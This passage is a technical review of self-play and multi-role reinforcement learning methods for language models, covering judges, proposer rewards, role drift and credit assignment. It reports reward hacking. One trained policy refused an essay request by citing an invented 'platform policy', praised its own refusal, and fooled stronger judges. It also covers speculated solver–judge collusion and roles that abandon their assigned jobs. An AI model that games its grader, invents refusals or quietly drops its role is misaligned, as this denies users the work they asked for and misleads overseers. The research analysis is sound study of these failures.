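Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, to compare the responses in these pairs. It agreed with 87.9% of the role labels in the first round and about 66% in later ones. It agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask labels in the first round, and agreement did not pass 50% until the fourth, though it later reached roughly 70–80%. With equal numbers of each kind, Opus would have agreed with only about 55% of the judge's first-round labels, close to the 50% expected by chance.

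The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B reward model already trained on other preference data. J-Zero's challenger and solver use no outside tasks or answers, but the judge's earlier training supplies a good deal of outside information about what counts as a good response.

The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The checkable tasks cover mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions, and language models grade the open-ended ones.

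| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, the solver gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 9.5 and 11.2 for the full system. Updating the judge mattered more as training went on. The solver stopped improving after about three rounds with a frozen judge, while the full system continued to improve through round 10. R-Zero peaked at round 2 in this comparison. For every method, Chu and colleagues used the benchmark scores themselves to decide when to stop, which probably inflates the results a little.

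The mathematics results are the best evidence for J-Zero that doesn't depend on its judge. The tests are scored against answer keys, so a response that only appeals to the judge would not do well on them. The solver's reward in training came only from the judge, yet its average accuracy on these tests rose from 44.3% to 51.2% for the 4B model and from 45.4% to 55.3% for the 8B model.

The open-ended results are harder to trust because the graders could share the training judge's weaknesses, and the role pairs could make those weaknesses worse. If the solver found a trick that fooled the judge, its response would still count as better than an honest response from the challenger, so the judge would learn to prefer the trick. In this form of collusion between the solver and the judge, both roles' training signals would look healthy while the responses got worse. Chu and colleagues do not report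 this happening.

### When a stronger judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) shows an example of such a trick. Liu and colleagues used the large model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the reference judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues then froze the judges and used them to train other models, called policies, to answer general requests.

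Most policies trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually received the maximum score of 9 from that judge. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both the training judge and the reference judge. But Liu and colleagues read the responses of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to cheat. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, saying that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then invented the policy and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout.

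A high score from the reference judge is therefore not good evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick, and it still gave the responses high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which graded the policy on Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues used for J-Zero. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section, higher than Gemini 2.5. The reference judge is still useful for detecting a policy that scores well only with its training judge, but this trick worked on both judges, and people discovered that only by reading the responses.

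A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict how well training with that judge would work. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and a 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving according to the reference judge's scores. Detailed rubrics raised the 14B judge's agreement to 89.7, but the policies trained with it still ended up with poor scores from the reference judge.

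Learning from the reference judge's reasoning appears to have prevented the decline, since reasoning judges trained only on its scores led to the same decline as non-reasoning judges. Perhaps the judges trained on its reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so a trick that earned undeserved high scores from them was likely to work on the reference judge too.

### Does the challenger need training?

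R-Zero's challenger needs its own round of reinforcement learning before the solver can train. Deng and colleagues' Direct Self-Evolving Optimization (DEO), from September 2026, leaves that out. A frozen model writes 2,000 questions per round and proposes a changed version of each one. The solver attempts the new version, which earns a score based on R-Zero's uncertainty reward and repetition penalty. The new version replaces the old one with probability

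min(1, exp((new score − old score) / β))

A version with a higher score always replaces the old one. With β = 0.2, a version whose score is 0.2 lower still replaces the old one 37% of the time, which keeps the search from settling too early. Each question goes through up to five proposed changes. In one case, the model turned a routine remainder calculation into a question about the smallest exponent that gives a certain remainder, which raised the uncertainty score from 0 to 0.89.

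The formula comes from the objective for training a challenger. If the challenger must stay close to its original distribution of questions, the best distribution is the original one with each question's probability multiplied by exp(score / β). DEO samples directly from an approximation of that distribution.

Deng and colleagues compared three methods after three rounds, using the average of seven mathematics benchmarks.

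| Starting model | Untrained | Frozen generator, no changes | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO matched or beat R-Zero in 52–61% less time, but some of the score differences are very small. With the 8B model, one extra correct answer among the 30 problems of AIME 2024 accounts for about two thirds of DEO's lead over R-Zero.

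Training the challenger added little in this comparison. R-Zero scored only slightly higher than the frozen generator on the two Qwen models, despite using more candidate questions there, and scored lower on OctoThinker. DEO still uses a version of the proposer's reward to choose questions, so it does not show that the reward is unnecessary. Even the unmodified frozen generator relied on a filter that removed questions with too much or too little agreement. The results support the narrower conclusion that the score can be used to choose questions without updating the challenger's weights.

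Other experiments found a larger benefit from training the challenger. In R-Zero's first round, a trained challenger improved the solver's mathematics score by 3.7 points at 4B and 1.5 at 8B compared with an untrained one. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the challenger in their system lowered the 8B solver's score by 3.8 points. Their challenger had to write questions about specific recorded errors, which may have required training.

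## Proposer rewarded for helping with chosen problems: Self-Guided Self-Play and CompassPlay

Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, even if practising them doesn't help the solver with anything else. Suppose the goal is to prove a hard inequality. One proposer writes a lemma the proof needs, while another takes a loosely related fact and pads it with irrelevant clauses. If the solver proves each statement in two of eight attempts, both proposers earn the same solve-rate reward. *GASP* (2026) describes this as a major problem with proposer–solver training, and guides its proposer with real coding problems that are very hard for the solver.

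Two other methods from 2026 change the proposer's reward. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a language model judges whether each new problem is relevant to a chosen target. CompassPlay calculates whether training on the new problem would move the solver's parameters in a direction that helps it solve a chosen set of reference problems.

### A conjecturer, a solver and a Guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) and applied it to theorems written in Lean, whose compiler checks every proof. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, most of them school, contest and undergraduate problems translated automatically into Lean.

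Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B play the roles of solver, conjecturer (the proposer) and Guide. The solver and conjecturer train separately, and the Guide stays fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times.
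3. The Guide scores the new theorems.
4. The trainer updates the solver on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proves more than half the time, and updates the conjecturer on its own reward.

That reward is

conjecturer's reward = solve-rate term × Guide's score

The solve-rate term is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. It is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates three things: relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. Then

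Guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

unless the complexity is 3 or 4, in which case the score is 0. The highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the target is to prove that a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 for all positive a, b and c. The next table gives invented ratings for three theorems about positive numbers. The solver proves each theorem in two of eight attempts.

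| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y + z)(1/x + 1/y + 1/z) ≥ 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| If c < 100, then a³ + b³ ≥ a²b + ab² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| a³ + b³ ≥ a²b + ab², or c > 10, or a + b = 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With x = b + c, y = c + a and z = a + b, the first theorem gives the target after a little algebra. The first clause of the third theorem is always true, so its other two clauses are unnecessary. A reward based on solve rate alone would give all three theorems 0.75.

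Because the formula adds the ratings, an irrelevant theorem can earn a moderate reward. A clearly written theorem with a relevance of 1 gets a Guide score of 4, half the maximum. SGS therefore also relies on the conjecturer's prompt, which contains the target, to keep new theorems relevant.

### Results on the target theorems

After about 200 rounds, the 7B solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes.

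A comparison with reinforcement learning on the targets alone is more informative. Bailey and colleagues tried three versions of this and used the best as their baseline. They fitted a curve to the share of targets each method had proved at least once, and estimated where it would level off. The estimate for SGS was 67.1%, 7% higher than for the baseline. The baseline never proved 1,346 of the targets in 4 million generated outputs. SGS proved almost 10% of these, although it had generated 8 million outputs by then.

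The compiler makes these results hard to fake. But the researchers measured the solver's success on the same theorems it trained on, so the results don't show how much better it became at proving new ones.

### Conjecturer collapse

Without the Guide, the conjecturer drifted away from the targets, and its theorems gradually became long and convoluted. Over 80% of them eventually had "either/or" conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The solver could learn from more of these theorems than under full SGS, yet it proved fewer targets.

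Although the theorems changed a lot, the estimated final solve rate only fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the fit. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1%. That figure doesn't include differences between training runs, which could be larger. The collapse only became severe after about 4 million outputs, so it might do more harm in a longer run.

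Showing the conjecturer a target mattered more than the Guide. In another version, the conjecturer saw no target and earned only the solve-rate term. It wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than the baseline. The version without the Guide differed only in showing the conjecturer a target, and it clearly beat the baseline.

Bailey and colleagues also froze the conjecturer while still training the solver. This worked better than having no conjecturer, but worse than training one without the Guide. The solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem the frozen conjecturer could write, so fewer and fewer of them were useful for training.

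For the last 300 targets that SGS proved, the solver trained on more of the theorems written for each target as it got closer to proving that target. This increase is consistent with those theorems being stepping stones, but it could also happen because a stronger solver can prove more theorems of every kind.

### Human judgement in the Guide's rubric

The Guide judges theorems by criteria that the researchers wrote into its prompt. During a long test run, they read the conjecturer's theorems, identified flaws and changed the prompt to penalise them. The final rubric gives the worst complexity rating to a conclusion made of many unrelated "or" clauses.

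The Guide's success at preventing such conclusions therefore shows that a 7B model can apply a rule people wrote after seeing the problem. It is weaker evidence for the paper's main hypothesis, that language models can judge whether one problem will help with another. A short program that counts the "or" symbols in a conclusion might have prevented much of the collapse, but the ablations do not include one. If the conjecturer learned a different trick, people might have to notice it and change the rubric again.

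Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training the Guide on the solver's later progress, for example by treating a theorem as useful if the solver proves the target soon after practising on that theorem.

### A solver without variety

The conjecturer's reward also depends on the solver's attempts varying. Suppose the solver averages 50% accuracy on 100 new theorems. If its attempts at each theorem differ, many theorems will have solve rates between 0 and 1. If it writes the same proof for a theorem every time, it might prove 50 theorems in all eight attempts and the other 50 in none. Its accuracy is still 50%, but the conjecturer gets no reward for any of the theorems.

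Something close to this happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-based method like GRPO. The solver's outputs quickly became almost deterministic, its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the conjecturer stopped learning. The estimated final solve rate was essentially the same as with CISPO without a conjecturer. In the main experiment, the solver's outputs stayed more varied because it trained only on correct proofs of theorems it proved at most half the time. The researchers think a group-based method could also work with an added incentive for variety.

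### CompassPlay: estimating what a task teaches

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) replaces the judge with an estimate of how training on a task would affect the solver. It starts with reference problems that have known solutions. Let θ be the solver's parameters and L_ref(θ) its average loss on those solutions, which is lower when the solver gives them higher probability.

The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a training step subtracts a small multiple of it. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a checked solution to the proposed task, g_ref the gradient of L_ref, and η the step size. One step on the task would lower the reference loss by

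L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η(g · g_ref)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. The approximation is accurate when the step is small. CompassPlay then divides by the lengths of both gradients:

proposer's reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

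Suppose the solver has two parameters instead of billions, and g_ref is (3, 4). The solver succeeds on two of eight attempts at each of four tasks.

| Task | Gradient g | g · g_ref | CompassPlay's reward | Solve-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | (6, 0) | 18 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 | −1 | 0.75 |

Training on task C would leave the reference loss almost unchanged, and training on task D would raise it. With a step size of 0.01, task B would lower the loss by about 0.18 and task A by only 0.05. Task A still gets the higher reward because the cosine measures improvement relative to the size of the update, rather than total improvement.

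Ignoring length prevents a proposer from increasing its reward by writing tasks with large gradients that are no better aligned with the reference. In one run of each version, accuracy was 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics with the cosine than with g · g_ref.

CompassPlay still filters tasks by solve rate, so only those that the solver gets right sometimes but not always can earn the new reward. It also recalculates both gradients as the solver changes, so a task that was useful early in training may earn less later.

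Two systems from June 2026 had already used similar rewards. In *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes software-repair tasks, and its reward for each task is the cosine similarity between the task's gradient and the gradient of a trusted set of repair tasks. The full system raised a 9B model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 50.4%, but the ablations did not remove the gradient reward, so its contribution is unclear. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the idea to train a model that writes questions and answers from textbook passages.

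### CompassPlay against a solve-rate reward

The coding experiments used Absolute Zero's training set-up with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference was 32 mathematics problems with human-written solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver practised only on generated coding tasks. The table gives average percentage accuracy late in training and the cost of 200 steps.

| Training | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks | GPU-hours |
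|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Solver and proposer, solve-rate reward | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Solver and proposer, CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The last two rows average three runs. The 1.5-point gain in coding is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.2 points for CompassPlay and 0.7 for the solve-rate reward. The 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less certain, because CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The weaker evidence in mathematics is a little surprising, since the reference problems were mathematical and should have steered the solver towards mathematics most of all.

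CompassPlay also cost about a third more, mainly because of the extra gradient calculations. At equal cost, much of the advantage disappears:

| GPU-hours | Coding: CompassPlay | Coding: solve-rate reward | Mathematics: CompassPlay | Mathematics: solve-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| 60 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| 69 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

The solve-rate reward was ahead on both subjects at 40 GPU-hours, but CompassPlay led by a point or less at 69 GPU-hours. CompassPlay's possible advantage in coding is therefore higher final accuracy rather than faster improvement.

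A more direct way to measure what a task teaches is to train a copy of the solver on it and test the copy. An earlier method, SOAR, does this for groups of tasks. CompassPlay tests its own version of SOAR, which needed 16 short training runs per step and used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps. Its final accuracy was 42.2% in coding and 33.2% in mathematics, both lower than before training. This confirms that the approach takes a lot of compute. But the poor accuracy is weak evidence of how well SOAR can work, because the researchers ran their version only once and had to change five details of the original recipe.

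### How many reference problems are enough?

CompassPlay, unlike the solve-rate reward, uses human solutions to determine which coding tasks are worth practising. A small or unrepresentative set of these solutions could lead it to reward the proposer for the wrong tasks.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of reference questions in INFUSER, using a 4B model. With 100 and 200 questions, the average benchmark scores were 32.1% and 32.4%, lower than the 33.2% they got by freezing the question writer. With 800, the score was 33.5%. These are single runs with small differences, but they suggest that CompassPlay's 32 problems may be too few. The 32 could still be enough because CompassPlay calculates its reference gradient from written solutions, while INFUSER estimates it from the solver's own attempts, which adds noise.

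INFUSER also adjusts each gradient to match the update its optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) would make. When Chen and colleagues used a plain cosine instead, an 8B model's results in mathematics and general reasoning fell to about the level reached with a frozen question writer. CompassPlay uses the plain cosine and still beat the solve-rate reward, so the adjustment may matter more in some settings.

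Chen and colleagues also tried the seemingly simpler approach of training the solver directly on their 800 reference questions. Its accuracy rose to 86.5% on those questions but was only 38.4% on 9,038 others from the same source. INFUSER scored 41.9% on the reference questions and 39.2% on the others. It avoided memorising the reference questions, but its advantage on the unseen ones was only 0.8 percentage points.

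INFUSER's reward was not a good measure of progress, either. It dropped within about 20 rounds and then stayed just above zero while the solver continued to improve. When Chen and colleagues froze the solver, the reward rose. In normal training, the solver learns quickly from the latest questions, so similar questions become less useful and the question writer has to find new ones. The reward for UTRL's tester fell for a similar reason when its opponent improved.

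### Copying the reference

CompassPlay's Lean experiment used the same 3,323 targets as SGS, but gave the proposer a target that the solver had already proved, called the seed. The solver's proof of the seed served as the reference, so this version needed no human solutions.

The proposer soon learned to copy the seed. A copy has almost the same proof as the original, so the two gradients point in almost the same direction. After 39 rounds, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were identical to their seeds except for theorem and variable names. SGS gives the conjecturer less incentive to copy because its targets are unproved, so a copy would usually have a solve rate of zero and earn no reward.

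To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens that the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.98 and a J of 0.9 would earn about 0.10, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and a J of 0.4 would earn 0.18. After 40 rounds with this change, only 1.0% of the eligible theorems were renamed copies.

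CompassPlay matched the solve-rate reward's 150-round result after 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. But progress was slow by then, so this large saving corresponds to a small difference in targets proved. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with CompassPlay and 2,010 with the solve-rate reward, in one run of each.

The version that mostly copied its seeds also did slightly better than the solve-rate reward, by an average of 3.1 targets between rounds 15 and 115. The revised version's average lead was 13.6. If mostly copying can match a solve-rate reward, the number of targets proved may not depend much on the quality of the new theorems in this set-up. The choice of reference may be part of the reason, because lowering the loss on a theorem the solver can already prove does not necessarily bring the solver closer to proving the others.

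## Decomposer and solver rewarded for the final answer: role drift

An alternative to separate rewards is to reward every role only for the final answer. No role can then earn more by making the team worse, but the reward also doesn't depend on which role does which part of the work. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, found that a role trained this way can abandon its job while the team's accuracy rises, which they call role drift. A mild example is the evaluator that Zeng and colleagues trained on a shared reward, which largely learned to spot unfinished answers.

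### A decomposer that gives away the answer

The first experiment used questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts to answer. A decomposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read each question and some supporting passages and split the question into simpler ones. A much smaller solver, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answered these in order. The decomposer was prompted not to write down answers it found in the passages, and to refer to the first sub-question's answer as "#1" instead.

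In one example, the question is which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question was where Imperial, Texas, is. Its next two already named Pecos County, which the decomposer had found in the passages, so they did not depend on the solver's first answer.

With a reward only for the final answer, accuracy rose from about 24% to 55% over ten passes through the training data. The share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%, tripling in a single pass after the fourth. The small solver could copy an answer more reliably than work one out, so the decomposer could raise the reward immediately by including the answer in a sub-question.

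### A reader that stops following the passage

The second experiment used yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. One 3B model wrote a search query, a fixed search program found a Wikipedia passage, and a second 3B model, the reader, was supposed to answer from that passage.

Cao and colleagues tested the reader by changing the passages to imply the opposite answer. For example, the original passages for "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?" put both in California, and the altered ones put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that relies on the passages should answer "no". Accuracy on the altered passages fell from 86% to 59% during training, although accuracy on the ordinary task improved.

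Cao and colleagues conclude that the reader had started to answer from memory. It did follow the passage less often in the test, but a reader that always remembered the true answer would score 0% on the altered passages. A score of 59% could mean that the reader recalled the true answer on two fifths of the questions, or that it guessed on four fifths of them. The final-answer reward could encourage guessing as well as recall, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, while replying that the passage has no answer gets no reward.

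### Role utility and Role Anchor

To reduce role drift, Cao and colleagues compare a model's predictions under a role prompt, which describes the job in full, with its predictions under a neutral prompt, which leaves out the part that defines the role. The decomposer's neutral prompt still includes the instruction to write sub-questions with "#1" references. Its role prompt adds a worked example and a warning against writing answers.

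Let h be the text so far and v a possible next token. The role utility is

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

It is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Role Anchor, their remedy, keeps these utilities close to their values before reinforcement learning. At each position it takes the model's five most likely tokens, subtracts the average utility from each one's utility, and does the same with a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two sets of numbers. Training then maximises

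final-answer reward − λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the anchor and the penalties for all the roles are added together.

Subtracting the average matters because adding the same amount to every token's utility doesn't change the model's preferences between tokens. Without this step, the penalty could discourage improvements unrelated to the model's role.

In an invented example, the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue with "#1" or "Nepal". The table includes only these two tokens.

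| Model | Role prompt: "#1" | Role prompt: "Nepal" | Neutral prompt: "#1" | Neutral prompt: "Nepal" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| The role prompt has lost its effect | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 1.08 |
| Both prompts now favour "Nepal" more | 45% | 45% | 10% | 80% | 0 |

Before training, the utilities are 0.69 for "#1" and −1.39 for "Nepal". Subtracting their average gives +1.04 and −1.04. In the second row both are zero, so the penalty is 1.04², or 1.08.

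In the third row, the decomposer gives away the answer 45% of the time, up from 10%, but the method misses this. The penalty is zero because the role prompt still shifts the odds by the same factor. Role Anchor preserves the difference that the prompt makes, which is only a proxy for doing the job. The method also depends on the prompt having a useful effect before training, and the role prompt lowered the share of sub-questions containing the answer only from 21% to 13%.

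### Drift and accuracy with the anchor

The gap did not cause trouble in the experiments. The table gives percentages near the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Measure | Final-answer reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and solver: accuracy | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| Sub-questions that contain the answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |
| Search and reader: accuracy | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| Reader's accuracy with altered passages | 58.9 | 86.9 |
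| Reader's accuracy with unrelated passages | 18.7 | 3.0 |

Role Anchor kept both roles close to their original behaviour and made training about a fifth slower. The reader lost 6.7 points of accuracy. The decomposer and solver gained an average of 5.7 points with the anchor, compared with 31.0 without it, a reduction of 82%. Cao and colleagues report a reduction of 86%, averaged across runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

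They interpret the loss as measuring how much of the improvement came from breaking the role. However, the anchor may also have blocked legitimate learning. When they varied its strength, accuracy fell at medium settings and partly recovered to 35% at the strongest. The main results report 29.7% for that same setting. If the loss measured only dependence on drift, a stronger anchor should not have raised accuracy.

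They also compared the direction of each update with a "drift direction". The average cosine similarity was 0.50 without the anchor and about zero with it. But the drift direction was the average of the unanchored updates, so it included everything the decomposer learned, good or bad. It would be useful to compare the anchor with a penalty for any departure from the original model, and with a simple role reward that subtracts points whenever a sub-question contains the answer, which a program can check against the key.

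### Does drift matter if accuracy improves?

The drifted decomposer is better if only correct answers matter, because it helps the pair answer 55% of questions instead of 30%. The original division of labour may have been poor, since the solver was too weak for many of its questions and the decomposer already had the passages.

Cao and colleagues reply that a system may need more than correct answers on today's questions. Developers add a search stage so that a system can use new information, and a reader that ignores the passage makes that stage pointless. On the altered passages, which simulate a change in the facts, the anchored reader was right 87% of the time and the drifted one 59%. This is a strong argument for the reader, because the test is a second measure of final task success under conditions the designers care about.

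Cao and colleagues' case for preserving the decomposer's role is weaker. They argue that drift prevents several solvers from working in parallel and makes the reasoning harder to audit. But in this pipeline, giving away the intermediate answers would make parallel work easier, because a solver can start immediately on a sub-question that names Pecos County, while one that refers to "#1" has to wait for the first answer. The concern about auditing is more convincing, because the sub-questions and answers look like step-by-step reasoning even when the solver is only copying. They also warn that the shortcut may not transfer to a new solver, but do not test this.

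### Tracing credit back from the final answer

Designers can also derive a separate signal for each role from the final answer. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does this with a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that criticises it and a refiner that writes the final answer. For each question, the generator writes several solutions, the verifier writes several criticisms of each solution, and the refiner writes several answers for each criticism. This forms a tree whose leaves are the refiner's answers, which the trainer checks against the answer key.

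A criticism's value is the share of its refined answers that are right, and a solution's value is the average value of its criticisms. This scores each step without a separate reward model. Suppose a solution receives three criticisms, and the refiner writes three answers after reading each one. If three, two and none of the answers are right, respectively, the criticisms have values of 1, 0.67 and 0, and the solution has a value of 0.56. Solutions and criticisms with values above one half serve as good training examples for their role, and those with lower values serve as bad ones.

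These values measure how useful an output is to the later roles. A wrong solution that the later roles always repair gets a value of 1, and so does a "criticism" that just states the right answer. The method therefore distinguishes between the roles but doesn't discourage one from doing another's job.

### Counterfactual credit

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, used removal-based credit instead. A thinker writes some reasoning, and a solver reads it and gives the final answer. The thinker's credit is

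credit = team's result − result when the solver works alone

If the team succeeds 70% of the time and the solver alone succeeds 60%, the thinker's average credit is 0.10. A critic that raised a team's success rate from 60% to 70% would receive the same average credit.

During training, the credit for any one attempt is much less precise, because the trainer pairs each team attempt with a single solo attempt. Here are four invented attempts at one question:

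| Attempt | Team | Solver alone | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | 0 |

The thinker's reasoning led to a right answer in attempts 1 and 4 and a wrong one in attempt 3, but received the same credit all three times. The solo attempts were made without that reasoning, so each solo result is paired with a team attempt by chance.

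GRPO makes this worse. It already compares attempts at the same question, so the solver's solo success rate cancels out, like the Mistake Book term in Code-A1's tester reward, and the solo attempts add only noise. If the solver succeeds 70% of the time with the thinker and 60% alone, subtracting an independent solo result raises the variance of the thinker's reward from 0.21 to 0.45. Averaging the solo results first would remove the noise, but the thinker's advantages would then be the same as under a shared reward. Li and colleagues also rescale the credit before using it, which doesn't solve the problem.

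The solver's reward does change what it learns, because it mixes the team's result with the solo result. The weight on the team's result depends on how much the thinker has helped recently. In the 70% and 60% example, that weight would be about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a thinker that doesn't help, so the solver is rewarded nearly as much for succeeding alone as for succeeding with the thinker.

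### What counterfactual credit gained and cost

Li and colleagues trained both roles on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, after training with GRPO.

| Model | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit | Counterfactual credit, thinker removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
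| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | Not given |

Counterfactual credit scored higher than the shared reward in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. It scored higher in 13 of the 18 comparisons across all the benchmarks, but on AMC23, a set of 40 problems, the 7B model's accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 45.0%. When trained with a different algorithm, GSPO, OLMo 3 7B scored 84.4% on MATH-500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with the shared reward. These are all single runs, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

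The last column suggests that some of the gain came from the solver getting better at working alone. For the Llama and Qwen2.5-7B models, the solver trained with counterfactual credit did slightly better alone than the whole team trained with the shared reward. This may be because the solver practised working alone and its reward depended partly on how well it did.

That practice also adds the most computation, because every team attempt needs another solution from the solver and another check of the answer. Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward team the same amount of computation, so the comparison favours their method.

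### Which counterfactuals are valid?

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) works out which of these comparisons a trainer can safely use. A signal is safe if it gives a role the same average update as rewarding that role for the system's result. Subtracting a baseline meets this condition if, for a given prompt, the baseline's expected value does not depend on what the role wrote, because every output then loses the same amount on average and none is favoured.

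This gives different verdicts on several common signals:

- **Replacing a role's output with its usual behaviour:** The baseline is the average result when the role writes a new output, the agents working in parallel with it keep theirs, and any later roles respond afresh. This is always valid.
- **Removing one role from the full team:** This is valid as long as the remaining system can run. In a pipeline, the later roles must work again without the removed role's message, because text they wrote in response to it would make the baseline depend on it.
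- **Comparing two smaller teams:** If both sides of the comparison leave out some of the agents, nothing guarantees that the difference gives the right update for the full team.
- **Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system used:** This is generally biased if the choice depends on the answers. Suppose a program picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise, and both are right. Agent 1 earns 0.8 on average, although the system would do equally well without it.

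Ben-Gal and Tong's theorem also implies that a valid signal can help only by reducing noise, because it gives the same average update as the shared reward. Such a signal therefore can't prevent role drift. A decomposer that gives away answers makes the team more successful, so removing the decomposer would show that it contributes a lot.

Lower noise can still help in a large team, where each agent's reward depends partly on the luck of all the others. Ben-Gal and Tong trained Llama-3.2-3B agents on GSM8K in a system that used one agent's answer to each question. With three agents, none of the valid signals was clearly better than another. With nine agents and a random choice of answer, agents trained with a removal signal beat those trained with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three learning rates, accuracy collapsed in four of ten agents with the shared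 reward and in none with the removal signal. But these agents all did the same job, so the experiment is weak evidence about a thinker and a solver.

### Writing the role rewards by hand

Designers who want roles to keep to their jobs have to include something about those jobs in the training. *UnityMAS-O* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that lets designers write a different reward for each role and choose which roles share a model. But two of the paper's three search workflows still give every role the same score for the final answer, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. These workflows include a role that splits up the question, so that role could drift as Cao and colleagues' decomposer did.

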